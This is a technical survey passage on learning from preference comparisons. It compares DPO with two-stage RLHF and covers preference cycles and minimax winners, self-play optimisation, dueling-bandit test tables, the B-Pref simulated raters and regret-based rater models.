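A language model's policy often has to represent more than the reward does, because it chooses a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the best probability for each token depends on everything that might follow it. Suppose that after token A, the reference policy is equally likely to choose a continuation with a reward of 2 or one with a reward of 0, and that after token B the reward is always 1. With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses A and B equally often, the best policy favours A by about 1.5 to 1, because it can learn to choose the better continuation more often. If the reference policy chooses that continuation only 10% of the time, the best policy favours B by about 1.7 to 1. The rewards are the same in both cases, so a reward model has to learn the same function, but DPO's policy has to learn different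 token probabilities.

Shi and colleagues use this fact to show that DPO can need more data even when both models are correct. In their construction, a response has two tokens, and each first token has d features, only k of which affect the reward directly. This sparsity can reduce the data needed to fit a reward model, but the best policy for the first token must also account for the second, which can make all d features matter. With n comparisons, the average squared error in the fitted reward differences is of order (k log d)/n for the reward model and at least of order d/n for DPO. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

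The reward model achieves the faster rate by searching for the best set of at most k features. With these numbers, there are about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten, far too many to try. For a practical method that penalises large weights, the theorem bounds the error at order √(k log d/n), which is smaller than d/n only when there are fewer than about 14,500 comparisons. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only once n is of order d², or about a million. The theorem therefore does not prove that the practical method beats DPO, although the method's actual error may be smaller than its bound. The theorem also covers only two-token responses and treats the weights for the second token as known. If the whole response is a single choice with linear features, the reward and the policy have the same weights and neither method has an advantage.

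*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related conclusion by comparing the number of features each method must learn. It measures the shortfall in reward, excluding the penalty, for a linear reward with d_R features and a policy with d_P features. When both models are correct, estimation error contributes a term of order √(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. Both methods also have a term proportional to β, because the penalty keeps them away from the policy with the highest reward. If β is of order √(d_P/n), so is DPO's estimation term, and the method with fewer features to learn has the smaller error. With 10 reward features and 1,000 policy features, DPO's error would be ten times as large as RLHF's, and DPO would need 100 times as many comparisons to match it.

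When the true reward is not linear, Nika and colleagues find that two-stage RLHF has an extra error that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra error is multiplied by β, and they conclude that lowering β can control it. That does not work in the three-response example. With the unbalanced counts, DPO's implied rewards are 0.40, −0.40 and 0 for every β, and a smaller β only concentrates the policy on the response with the highest implied reward. At β = 0.1, the policy chooses response 1 about 98% of the time. Its expected reward is close to 2, while the best policy of the same form gets close to 3.

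### Whether the examples apply to language models

A policy with one parameter and three responses is far simpler than a language model, and some of the proofs use even more artificial cases. For example, Shi and colleagues show that DPO can perform better when both classes are too small by using a policy class that contains every policy except the best one. Such examples prove that a failure is possible, but they don't show how common or how large it is in practice.

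Shi and colleagues therefore tested their predictions on GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from a safety dataset. As the ground truth, they used an existing reward model that scores harmlessness, although treating a trained model as the truth has its own problems. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last layer and its output. They repeated each experiment three times.

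The results matched the table. With the ground-truth reward and a weakened policy, two-stage RLHF beat online DPO. With a weakened reward model, online DPO won whether the policy was full or weakened. When both models were strong, two-stage RLHF's advantage grew as the reward multiplier rose from 0.4 to 1 to 4, which the theory of online DPO predicts. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 human comparisons, an explicit reward model did better than DPO's implied reward when data were scarce.

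These experiments show that restricting a real network can change which method performs better, but they do not isolate the effect of model size. In the strong-reward condition, two-stage RLHF used the ground-truth reward directly, while the weak reward model learned from a finite dataset. Some of the difference may therefore come from estimation error.

Shi and colleagues also point to larger studies that fit their predictions. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that two-stage RLHF with a perfect reward signal beat DPO on Llama models. Swamy and colleagues (2026) found that collecting data online helped DPO little on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. In Rafailov and colleagues' original DPO experiments, DPO beat two-stage RLHF that used a fairly weak reward model. These results are useful support, but Shi and colleagues chose them to match an existing theory, and the studies differ in many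 other ways.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, initially scored 25% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. After training on general preference data, it scored 27% with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro questions, it scored 47% with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO on held-out questions. The researchers also varied how much of the two smaller models they trained. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when they trained only the last block of layers or a small add-on to that block, as one would expect if DPO's problem were a policy class that is too small.

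The explanation is less convincing when Gopalan and colleagues train the whole model. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than its dataset has responses, so normally only offsets of zero will satisfy AuxDPO's condition exactly, which would reduce AuxDPO to DPO. They therefore enforce the condition approximately, one batch at a time, and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The offsets could be helping in some other way, perhaps by absorbing label noise. A model this large can also fit almost any reward on its training responses, at least near its starting point, so any misspecification would matter mainly for other responses.

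Yang and colleagues measured how often their condition fails for Llama 3 8B Instruct. With β = 0.1, the best policy would still favour the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs. The reward shifted the log-odds by only 0.20 on average, while the reference policy's log-odds had a standard deviation of 47. Much of that spread probably comes from length, since longer responses usually have a much lower total probability. An average shift of 0.20 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, at which a Bradley-Terry rater would prefer the better response only 50.5% of the time. The 45.5% figure therefore reflects how rarely such small rewards can overturn the reference policy's ranking, and isn't the share of pairs on which DPO and two-stage RLHF disagree.

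They then made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO, trained on the remaining pairs, had length-adjusted win rates of 15% to 17%. Their own method, CPO, reached 24% to 28% by requiring a larger margin in favour of the preferred response. DPO does badly with a poor reference policy, but none of these comparisons includes two-stage RLHF, whose penalty also ties it to that policy. CPO also changes the objective, so its higher win rate does not show that it is closer to the best policy under the original objective.

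Pukdee and colleagues provide evidence that the choice of pairs matters for reward models trained on real data. They fitted linear reward models to the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested them on the same general-purpose comparisons. The models trained on the two datasets that emphasize safety correctly predicted 74% and 75% of the test labels. The model trained on SHP predicted 78%, and the one trained on data from the same source as the test predicted 82%. A linear model cannot fit every kind of comparison equally well, so the pairs in its training set should affect what it learns. But the datasets also have different raters, whose preferences may differ. Relabelling all four training sets with the reward model that labelled the test set would separate the effect of the pairs from that of the raters.

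## Simulated preferences that contain cycles

In a preference cycle, A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. This is the clearest example of preferences that no reward can represent. No option beats both of the others, so it is not obvious which policy a learner should aim for.

### Three groups that form a cycle

Cycles can arise from pooling people whose own preferences are consistent. Suppose a simulated population has three groups:

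| Ranking, best first | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 35% |
| C, A, B | 25% |

To label a pair, the program picks a group at random according to these shares and uses that group's ranking. The ABC and CAB groups put A above B, so A beats B 65% of the time. The ABC and BCA groups put B above C, so B beats C 75% of the time. The BCA and CAB groups put C above A, so C beats A 60% of the time.

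Each of these raters would give a consistent order if asked all three questions. The cycle appears only because the dataset doesn't record who answered. If it recorded which group each label came from, a learner could fit a separate reward for each group.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood gives each option as many expected wins as it had in the data. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, A wins 52.5% of its comparisons (the average of 65% and 40%), B wins 55% and C wins 42.5%. The fit therefore ranks B first, with rewards of about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. It predicts that A beats B 48% of the time, but the true rate is 65%.

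When simulated raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the learned ranking depends on the mix of pairs in the dataset. If the dataset omits comparisons of A with C, a reward function can fit the remaining comparisons perfectly, and it ranks A first. Omitting A against B puts B first, and omitting B against C puts C first. The experimenter can therefore make any of the three options rank first without changing the raters.

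### The minimax winner and the gap

The minimax winner is a probability mix of options that no other option beats more than half the time. For a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins above one half are 0.25 for B over C, 0.10 for C over A and 0.15 for A over B, so the mix plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Its win rates confirm this:

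- against A: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.50
- against B: 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.50
- against C: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.50

Opponents that mix the three options cannot do better either, because their win rate is an average of these. The natural score for a learned policy π is its gap to equilibrium, which is how far its win rate against its strongest opponent falls below one half:

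gap(π) = 1/2 − min over b of P(π beats b)

| Policy | Strongest opponent | Win rate against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 40% | 0.10 |
| Always B | A | 35% | 0.15 |
| Always C | B | 25% | 0.25 |
| Each option equally often | B | 47% | 0.03 |
| Minimax winner | Any | 50% | 0 |

With unlimited balanced data and no KL penalty, a Bradley-Terry learner always chooses B. Its gap of 0.15 is more than four times the gap of an untrained policy that chooses at random. A KL penalty towards the uniform policy would shrink the gap but could not produce the minimax winner, because the fitted reward always makes B the most likely option and the minimax winner makes it the least likely.

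Small estimation errors also have only a small effect on the gap. If a learner estimates every win rate to within 5 percentage points and plays the minimax winner for its estimates, its true gap is at most 0.05. The probabilities in the estimated mix may still differ considerably from those in the true one, so the distance between them is a stricter score than the gap.

### Computing the equilibrium under a penalty

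With a KL penalty, an experimenter can look for the equilibrium by repeating the update Wu and colleagues use, which gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(P(a beats π)/β).

In the three-group example with β = 1, the calculation can start from the reference policy, which is uniform. Against that policy, A wins 51.7% of the time, B 53.3% and C 45%. The formula turns these win rates into probabilities of 33.9%, 34.4% and 31.7%. Applying it again gives 34.0%, 34.3% and 31.7%, and further updates change almost nothing.

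A weaker penalty moves the equilibrium towards the minimax winner but makes the calculation harder. In this example, each update near the equilibrium multiplies the remaining error by about √(p_A · p_B · p_C)/(2β), where p_A, p_B and p_C are the equilibrium probabilities:

| β | A | B | C | Error multiplier per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 32% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% | 0.92 |
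| 0.01 | 51% | 21% | 28% | 8.7 |
| 0 (minimax winner) | 50% | 20% | 30% | – |

Below a β of about 0.09, the multiplier exceeds one and the plain iteration does not converge. At β = 0.01, it jumps to a policy that mostly chooses B, then to one that mostly chooses A, which beats B, then to one that mostly chooses C, which beats A, and then back to B. Moving only 2% of the way towards each new policy makes the iteration converge.

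The table also shows that a strong penalty can make a cycle hard to detect. At β = 1, B is still slightly the most likely option, but even a learner that ignored the cycle would score well. The target must also account for the penalty. At β = 0.1, the unpenalised minimax winner has a gap of 0.007 when the penalty applies to both sides, slightly more than the uniform policy's 0.006.

### Self-play against a reward model

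*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a learner can find the minimax winner without fitting a reward. Its method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), sets the reward for each of a policy's outputs to the share of the policy's other outputs that it beats, so the reward changes as the policy changes.

Swamy and colleagues prove that a single learner can find an equilibrium, which normally takes two learners playing against each other. Two identical learners that start from the same policy always make the same updates, because the symmetry of the comparisons gives them the same losses. They also prove that the gap of the average policy over T rounds shrinks to zero as T grows, provided the learning algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T. This guarantee covers only the average, and the current policy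 may keep circling around it.

For control tasks, the method keeps a queue of recent trajectories, each a record of what the simulated robot did in one episode. It compares each new trajectory with everything in the queue, divides the resulting win rate equally among the time steps, and passes these rewards to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The competing method uses the same algorithm with rewards from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Swamy and colleagues kept updating that model with new comparisons during training, which makes it a stronger competitor than a reward model fitted once. When they stopped updating it partway through, performance consistently fell.

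#### The three-population test

The cyclic test has three actions and three groups of raters, and each group cares about only one pair of actions. A fraction a of the raters prefers the second action to the third, a fraction b prefers the third to the first, and a fraction c prefers the first to the second. The minimax winner plays the first, second and third actions with probabilities a, b and c, respectively.

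If indifferent raters answer at random, shares of 50%, 20% and 30% give exactly the same win rates as the ABC, BCA and CAB groups above. The two populations are quite different, but no number of anonymous comparisons could tell them apart.

Swamy and colleagues ran both methods for 50 million steps at a range of group shares and recorded how often each chose each action over the whole run. Self-play matched the minimax winner almost exactly. The reward-model learner typically chose one action nearly all the time, which was far from the correct mix.

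They had tried to prevent this by giving the reward-model learner a bonus for randomness 100 times as large as the self-play learner's, because with a smaller bonus or less frequent model updates it settled early on an arbitrary action. Self-play amounts to a reward that changes with the policy, so very frequent updates might in theory have let the reward model follow the cycle, but in practice they made training unstable. The result applies to a reward model that changes slowly compared with the policy, and leaves open whether a better-tuned update schedule could recover the right average.

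#### Circular preferences for a simulated ant

The next test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. The preference rule compares where two trajectories end. A trajectory loses to any that ends up to 45 degrees ahead of it, measured around the starting point, so the preferences form a cycle and no direction is best. This comparison has a weight of 0.7, and distance from the start, counted up to 10 units, has a weight of 0.3. Swamy and colleagues needed the distance term because the ant's angle changes too easily near the centre to be controlled.

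They could not compute the minimax winner for this task, but by symmetry it should spread its endpoints evenly around the circle at a sufficient distance. During training, the ant's endpoints traced full circles with a radius of about 10, and this held across ten random seeds.

This, too, is evidence about the average. The ant moved around the circle as training went on, so a copy saved at one moment would tend to end up in one direction and lose to a copy saved slightly later. Using the minimax winner would require saving many copies and picking one at random for each episode. Measuring the gap for both a single copy and the whole mixture would show how much this matters.

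The published code for the rule also has a flaw. When both trajectories end more than 10 units away, the distance term gives each of them the full score, so the two win probabilities do not add up to one. Among distant trajectories, this only adds the same constant to every score. In a general oracle, however, the two probabilities should add up to one for every pair, which is easy to check in other simulations.

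#### Noise and memory

The simulated preferences in the remaining tests contain no cycles. When the rater always preferred the trajectory with the higher hidden reward, self-play matched or beat the reward model on a set of standard control tasks, even though such labels suit a reward model well. Swamy and colleagues measured progress by the number of simulated time steps, not comparisons. Self-play used about 1 million comparisons per experiment and the reward model about 2.5 million. At the labelling speed that Christiano and colleagues reported, people would need about 1,000 hours to label the comparisons for self-play and 2,500 hours for the reward model.

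When the rater made random mistakes, with a fixed share of labels flipped, self-play performed about as well as the reward model on some tasks but noticeably worse on others. Self-play scores each trajectory only from its own comparisons. Suppose a trajectory truly beats 60 of the 100 in the queue and the rater errs 20% of the time. It will then win 56 comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so it is often hard to distinguish from a trajectory that truly beats only 50. A reward model pools the labels of many similar trajectories, so the errors partly cancel out. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned model of pairwise preferences might give self-play the same benefit.

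In the last test, the rater preferred episodes with as much total reward as possible, but no more than a set limit in the final quarter. A robot that stayed within the limit in every quarter could collect at most four times the limit. Self-play consistently exceeded that total by collecting more early on, while the reward-model learner often struggled to do so.

The cause here is a misspecified reward model. It scored each time step separately, with no memory of what the robot had already collected, so it could not represent the preference. A reward model that takes the whole trajectory as input could, so this result is an argument against memoryless per-step reward models, not against rewards in general.

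### Test matrices from dueling bandits

Research on dueling bandits has used fixed tables of win probabilities for much longer. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, used five sources of such tables, and later papers reuse several of them:

| Name | Options | Origin of the win probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Six rankers | 6 | Clicks on a search engine for scientific preprints |
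| Cyclic | 4 | Written by hand |
| Arithmetic | 8 | One half plus 0.05 for each place in the ranking |
| Sushi | 16 | Survey of 5,000 people in Japan |
| MSLR | 16 or 64 | Search rankers and a model of users' clicks |

Every one of these tables has a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. Even in Cyclic, option 1 beats each of the others 60% of the time. The other three options form a cycle in which 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each 90% of the time.

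The minimax winner for Cyclic is option 1. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to balanced comparisons also ranks option 1 first and correctly predicts its 60% win rates. It gets only the comparisons among the other options wrong. A learner can therefore do well on Cyclic even if it can't handle a cycle among the best options.

Komiyama and colleagues designed Cyclic to test which opponent shows with the least regret that an option is not the best. Option 2 loses to option 1, the best option, 60% of the time and to option 4 90% of the time. By their information measure, a comparison with option 4 provides about 18 times as much evidence against option 2. It adds twice as much regret, because neither option is the best, so the regret for the same evidence is about one-ninth as large. Their algorithm RMED2, which looks for such opponents, did much better on Cyclic than RMED1, which compares each candidate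 with the current favourite. RMED1 did better on all the other tables.

The table for the six rankers contains no cycle but still violates the Bradley-Terry model. Ranker 1 beats ranker 2 55% of the time, and ranker 2 beats ranker 4 55% of the time, so under Bradley-Terry ranker 1 should beat ranker 4 60% of the time, but it does so only 54% of the time. This violates what the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* calls strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the first option to beat the last at least as often as the first beats the middle one and the middle one beats the last.

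Researchers have often removed the harder cases. More than 90% of the subsets drawn from MSLR had a Condorcet winner, and Komiyama and colleagues excluded the rest. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) keeps only tables in which the Condorcet winner also has the highest average win rate. These choices are reasonable for algorithms that assume a single best option, but good results on such tables are weak evidence of how an algorithm will perform on data like the three-group example.

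*Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) drops the assumption that one option beats every other and looks for a Copeland winner, an option that beats the largest number of others. A Copeland winner always exists but may not be unique. In the three-group example, each option beats exactly one other, so all three are Copeland winners. A learner would therefore incur no regret under this definition, whichever option it chose.

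### Cycles built from features

The generalised bilinear model of Lee and colleagues computes preferences from the items' features, so it tests whether a learner can generalise from one pair to another, which a fixed table does not. Their simulations in effect place the items on a plane, where one item beats another if it lies less than half a turn away in a fixed direction of rotation.

Cycles can then affect the best items as well as the losers. If the points lie in random directions around the origin, any three form a cycle a quarter of the time, and a set of 20 items has a Condorcet winner only about four times in 100,000. But if the features are all positive numbers, most points lie on one side of the origin and a Condorcet winner is common. Lee and colleagues say they drew the features uniformly but do not give the range, so anyone repeating the experiment should check how many draws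 contain a Condorcet winner.

The experiments tested greedy sampling with 20 items described by five features and with 40 items described by ten. The first player used the equilibrium policy for the current estimate, while the second chose items uniformly at random to explore. Each run had 10,000 rounds, and the results were averaged over 20 seeds. The regret again counts only the first player's gap.

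Regret followed a log T curve with a strong penalty (β = 100) and a √T curve with a very weak one (β = 0.001). As the penalty weakened, total regret after 10,000 rounds first grew in proportion to 1/β and then levelled off. These results match the theoretical bound.

The theory also predicts that, with other constants fixed, the crossover occurs at a value of 1/β proportional to √T/(d² log(T/d)) for d features. Going from five features to ten should therefore lower this value to a little over a quarter of what it was. Two problem sizes are too few to confirm the formula, especially because the constants also change with the features. The curves do show that the fast rate still holds when preferences have no underlying reward, as long as the penalty is strong enough.

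### Whether the minimax winner is the right target

All these gaps and regrets assume that a learner should aim for the equilibrium. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* notes that researchers have proposed several definitions of the best option when there is no Condorcet winner, each with advantages and drawbacks. The main alternative to the minimax winner is the Borda winner, the option with the highest average win rate. In the three-group example, the Borda winner is B, which a Bradley-Terry model also picks from balanced data.

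Swamy and colleagues argue for the minimax winner partly because it always exists and agrees with the best policy whenever a reward explains the preferences. Also, if two populations have the same minimax winner, so does the merged population. Their main objection to picking a single option is that small errors can decide which group's preference is followed. In the example, a Bradley-Terry fit to 100 comparisons of each pair would put B ahead of A only about two-thirds of the time, and without a penalty the learner would put all its probability on whichever scored higher.

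(They call the option they argue against the Copeland winner, but their formula adds up winning margins, which makes it the Borda winner.)

Duplicate options provide another argument for the minimax winner over the Borda winner. Adding an exact copy of A to the three options changes the Borda winner from B to A, although nobody's preferences have changed. A now wins 52% of its comparisons on average, while B falls to 48% because it is compared with A twice. The minimax winner still gives C a probability of 30% and B a probability of 20%, and divides the remaining 50% between the two copies of A. This difference matters when a program can generate many near-identical options.

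The argument for the Borda winner is that it does better on average than the minimax winner. In the three-group example, the minimax winner is a mix that ties with every option, so it also ties with an opponent that chooses at random. The Borda winner, B, beats that opponent 53% of the time. If each rater gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, always choosing B earns an average of 1.10 points, while the minimax winner earns 1.00, the same as choosing at random. The minimax winner does protect against a rival who knows the policy and picks the best reply, but many applications have no such rival.

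The two rules can disagree without any cycle. In an example from *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, option 1 beats each of the others 60% of the time, and option 2 always beats option 3. The minimax winner is option 1 with probability 1, but option 2 has the higher average win rate, 70% against 60%. The preference for option 1 over option 2 is mild, and one could reasonably choose option 2 because nobody ever prefers option 3 to it. But that argument depends on option 3 being a realistic alternative. If nobody would ever offer it, only the comparison between options 1 and 2 matters, and that favours option 1.

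Neither rule can account for how strongly people feel. Suppose the 25% of raters who rank the options C, A, B care ten times as much as everyone else. On the same scale of points, C would then have the highest average benefit, with 5.35 points against 3.30 for A and 1.10 for B. The labels would be the same as if everyone cared equally, so detecting the difference would require other information, such as ratings or how much raters would give up to get the option they prefer.

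Randomising can also be unacceptable in itself. A developer who must choose one option for everyone cannot use a 50–20–30 mix and might prefer A, because its worst defeat (60% to 40%) is the mildest of the three. The same policy can look good or bad depending on the score. In the example, always choosing B has the highest average win rate but a gap of 0.15. An experimenter who knows the full table of win probabilities can report both the average win rate and the gap with almost no extra work.

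## Simulated raters in control tasks

In a control task, such as making a simulated robot walk, the policy chooses an action at every time step, and each action changes the situation it faces next. The rater compares short clips of behaviour instead of single actions, using the total of the task's built-in reward over each clip. The learner has no access to that reward. It usually follows two-stage RLHF, but its reward model predicts a reward for each time step, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses the total predicted reward for each clip. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments worked this way, and so did the reward-model learner that Swamy and colleagues compared with self-play.

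Each label covers a clip of dozens of time steps, so the learner has to work out which steps made the clip better. The best policy has no simple formula, because an action that brings little reward now may lead to higher rewards later, so experimenters usually substitute an agent trained directly on the true reward.

### The B-Pref rater, line by line

Lee and colleagues wrote the rater for their 2021 benchmark, B-Pref, as a short program. Given two clips, it works through up to four steps:

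1. **Skip.** If neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold, the program discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding.
2. **Tie.** If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, it labels the clips equally good, and the learner trains on a win probability of 50%.
3. **Choice.** Otherwise it draws the winner from the Bradley-Terry formula, with probability σ(β(G₁ − G₂)) for the first clip. G is a clip's total reward with step t of H multiplied by γ^(H−t).
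4. **Mistake.** It reverses the answer with probability ε.

The rationality β sets how reliably the rater picks the clip with the higher total. The rater chooses at random when β is zero and approaches always picking the better clip as β increases. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The discount γ models a rater with a short memory by giving earlier steps less weight. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight and the first 25 carry only 7%.

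B-Pref uses six settings. Each of the last five changes one feature of the perfect rater, called Oracle:

| Setting | Rationality β | Discount γ | Mistake rate ε | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Unlimited | 1 | 0 | None |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Mistake | Unlimited | 1 | 10% | None |
| Skip | Unlimited | 1 | 0 | Skip at 10% |
| Equal | Unlimited | 1 | 0 | Tie at 10% |
| Myopic | Unlimited | 0.9 | 0 | None |

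The thresholds are percentages of the reward that the current policy collects on average over the length of a clip, so they rise as the agent improves. If the agent averages 500 over an episode of 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip averages 25, and the Equal rater declares a tie when two totals differ by less than 2.5. (The benchmark's appendix prints the mistake rate as 0, which must be a slip, since Mistake would then be identical to Oracle.)

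With β = 1, the Stoc rater's reliability depends on the task's reward scale and clip length. Suppose one clip is better than another by 1% of the maximum reward at every step. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and clips last 50 steps, the totals differ by 0.5 and the rater picks the better clip 62% of the time. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and clips last 25 steps, the totals differ by 2.5 and the rater picks the better clip 92% of the time. The labels are also noisiest at the start of training, when the agent collects little reward and most clips have similar totals.

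### PEBBLE and PrefPPO in 2021

Lee and colleagues chose two walking tasks, Walker (a two-legged robot) and Quadruped (a four-legged robot), and two robot-arm tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into (sweeping an object into a target). Each run allowed 500 to 2,000 comparisons on the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks.

On the walking tasks, the score is the agent's average true return divided by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. On the arm tasks, it is the success rate. Each result is the interquartile mean of ten runs, the average of the middle half, so one very good or very bad run has little effect.

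The benchmark compared two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that uses the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and discards old experience after each update. PEBBLE keeps its old experience and recalculates the rewards for all of it whenever the reward model changes. It also begins with practice without labels, in which the agent earns a bonus for reaching situations unlike those it has seen. Without this practice, the first clips would show little except random twitching, and comparing them would teach the learner almost nothing.

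PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks, with the largest gains on the arm tasks. Lee and colleagues gave both algorithms the practice period and the same method of choosing pairs, so the difference must come mainly from how they reuse experience and update the policy. On the arm tasks, some of the difference may be unrelated to preferences. Lee and colleagues did not divide success rates on those tasks by what each algorithm achieves with the true reward, so a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm would score lower even with perfect knowledge of the reward.

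Both algorithms learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal raters but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, which give wrong labels. The Bradley-Terry loss helps explain why random mistakes do so much damage. Suppose the reward model correctly predicts that one clip beats another by 5. A wrong label then pulls the estimate down about 150 times as hard as a right label pulls it up. If one label in ten is wrong, the estimate shrinks to about 2.2, where the model predicts a 90% chance of winning. Every larger difference shrinks to the same value, so the model loses the distinction between a slightly better clip and a much better one.

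Lee and colleagues tried softening the labels by training on target probabilities of 95% and 5% instead of 100% and 0%. This barely helped on Walker with the Mistake rater. Softening changes correct and incorrect labels in the same way, so it doesn't help separate the two.

On Quadruped, the agents did better with the Equal and Skip raters than with Oracle. Equal probably helped because Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost identical, which pushes the learned rewards for those clips apart. A tie correctly indicates that the rewards are close.

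The benchmark also used Quadruped to compare ways of choosing pairs. The best methods picked pairs about which the reward model was uncertain, measured either by disagreement among three copies of the model or by how close one model's prediction was to 50%. Picking pairs to cover as many different situations as possible took longer to compute and did no better than choosing at random. With the Equal rater, the uncertainty methods received more ties than the others but still produced better agents, which fits the theoretical result that close pairs are the most informative. Shifting questions earlier or later in training, with the total fixed, made little difference on most tasks.

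### Tasks that need no reward

A high score shows that an agent learned from the preference labels only if it would have scored lower without them. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) tested this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The study replaced every reward in tasks from D4RL, a popular collection of such recordings, with either zero or the dataset's average reward. On many tasks, the trained agents did about as well as they did with the true reward.

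The table rescales some of the results so that a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100. The last two columns give scores for agents trained on a reward learned from error-free simulated comparisons.

| Dataset | Constant (average) reward | Learned, random pairs | Learned, pairs the models disagree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-quality data | 97 | 102 | 103 |
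| Hopper, medium-quality data | 104 | 90 | 94 |
| Small maze | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| Medium maze | −16 | 72 | 86 |

On Hopper, a constant reward scores 104 and the learned reward scores 94, so the learned reward's score is not evidence that the comparisons helped. In the mazes, the constant reward fails because the recordings show an agent travelling to randomly chosen places, and imitating them does not lead to the goal. The comparisons clearly help there, even though the learner used no more than 15 of them. Each score is an average of only three runs, so small differences mean little.

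Zero rewards can work with the algorithm that Shin and colleagues used for these results because it imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to better outcomes than expected. If all rewards are zero, no outcome is better than any other, so the algorithm becomes plain imitation, which is enough if the recorded behaviour is already good.

Imitation does not explain every case. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained on zero, random or reversed rewards often did better than both the policy that produced the data and a policy that imitated it. They tested several algorithms on dozens of datasets from D4RL and Meta-World, which includes the arm tasks used in B-Pref.

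They trace the effect to pessimism about unfamiliar situations. If recordings of a hopping robot stop when it falls, an agent that expects the worst in situations missing from the data will avoid falling, which is most of what the task requires, whatever rewards it is trained on. They recommend training every offline agent on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to measure how much of its performance comes from the data alone.

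B-Pref is less exposed to this problem because its agents collect their own experience, and a constant reward would not teach them to walk. However, its normalised score does not account for how well an agent performs without labels. Suppose an agent scores 200 after practising without labels, 550 after learning from comparisons and 900 with the true reward. Its normalised score is 550/900, or 61%, but the comparisons closed only half the gap between 200 and 900. Running the same agent without labels would provide the missing baseline.

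### Raters who judge by regret

The B-Pref rater judges a clip by the reward collected in it, and so ignores where the clip leaves the agent. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a rater that judges by regret, or how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is

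V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward that the best policy would collect from that point on. This use of the word concerns a single clip, not a learner's shortfall over many rounds.

Suppose an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another, two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a rater that sums rewards is indifferent. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With β = 1, a regret-based rater chooses the first clip 98% of the time.

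The two raters can lead a learner to different policies even with unlimited labels. Adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher total. The constant was harmless in the bandit problems, but here it can change which policy is best. If the experimenter adds 2 to every reward on the grid, each step gives a reward of 1 and the best policy avoids the goal forever. A rater that sums rewards would give the same labels in both versions, so the learner could not tell which policy was right. Regret-based labels would differ because the best policy differs. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason researchers often make every episode the same length, which removes the problem.

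Error-free labels cause another difficulty when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a gamble gives 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble averages 0.5, so it is better than the safe action, but if a win gave 9 it would average −0.5 and be worse. An error-free rater that looks only at rewards ranks winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing in both cases, so its labels don't show which action is better. A regret-based rater judges the decision rather than its result, so when a win gives 11 it prefers the gamble, even in a clip where the gamble loses. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels always identify the best policies, with or without noise.

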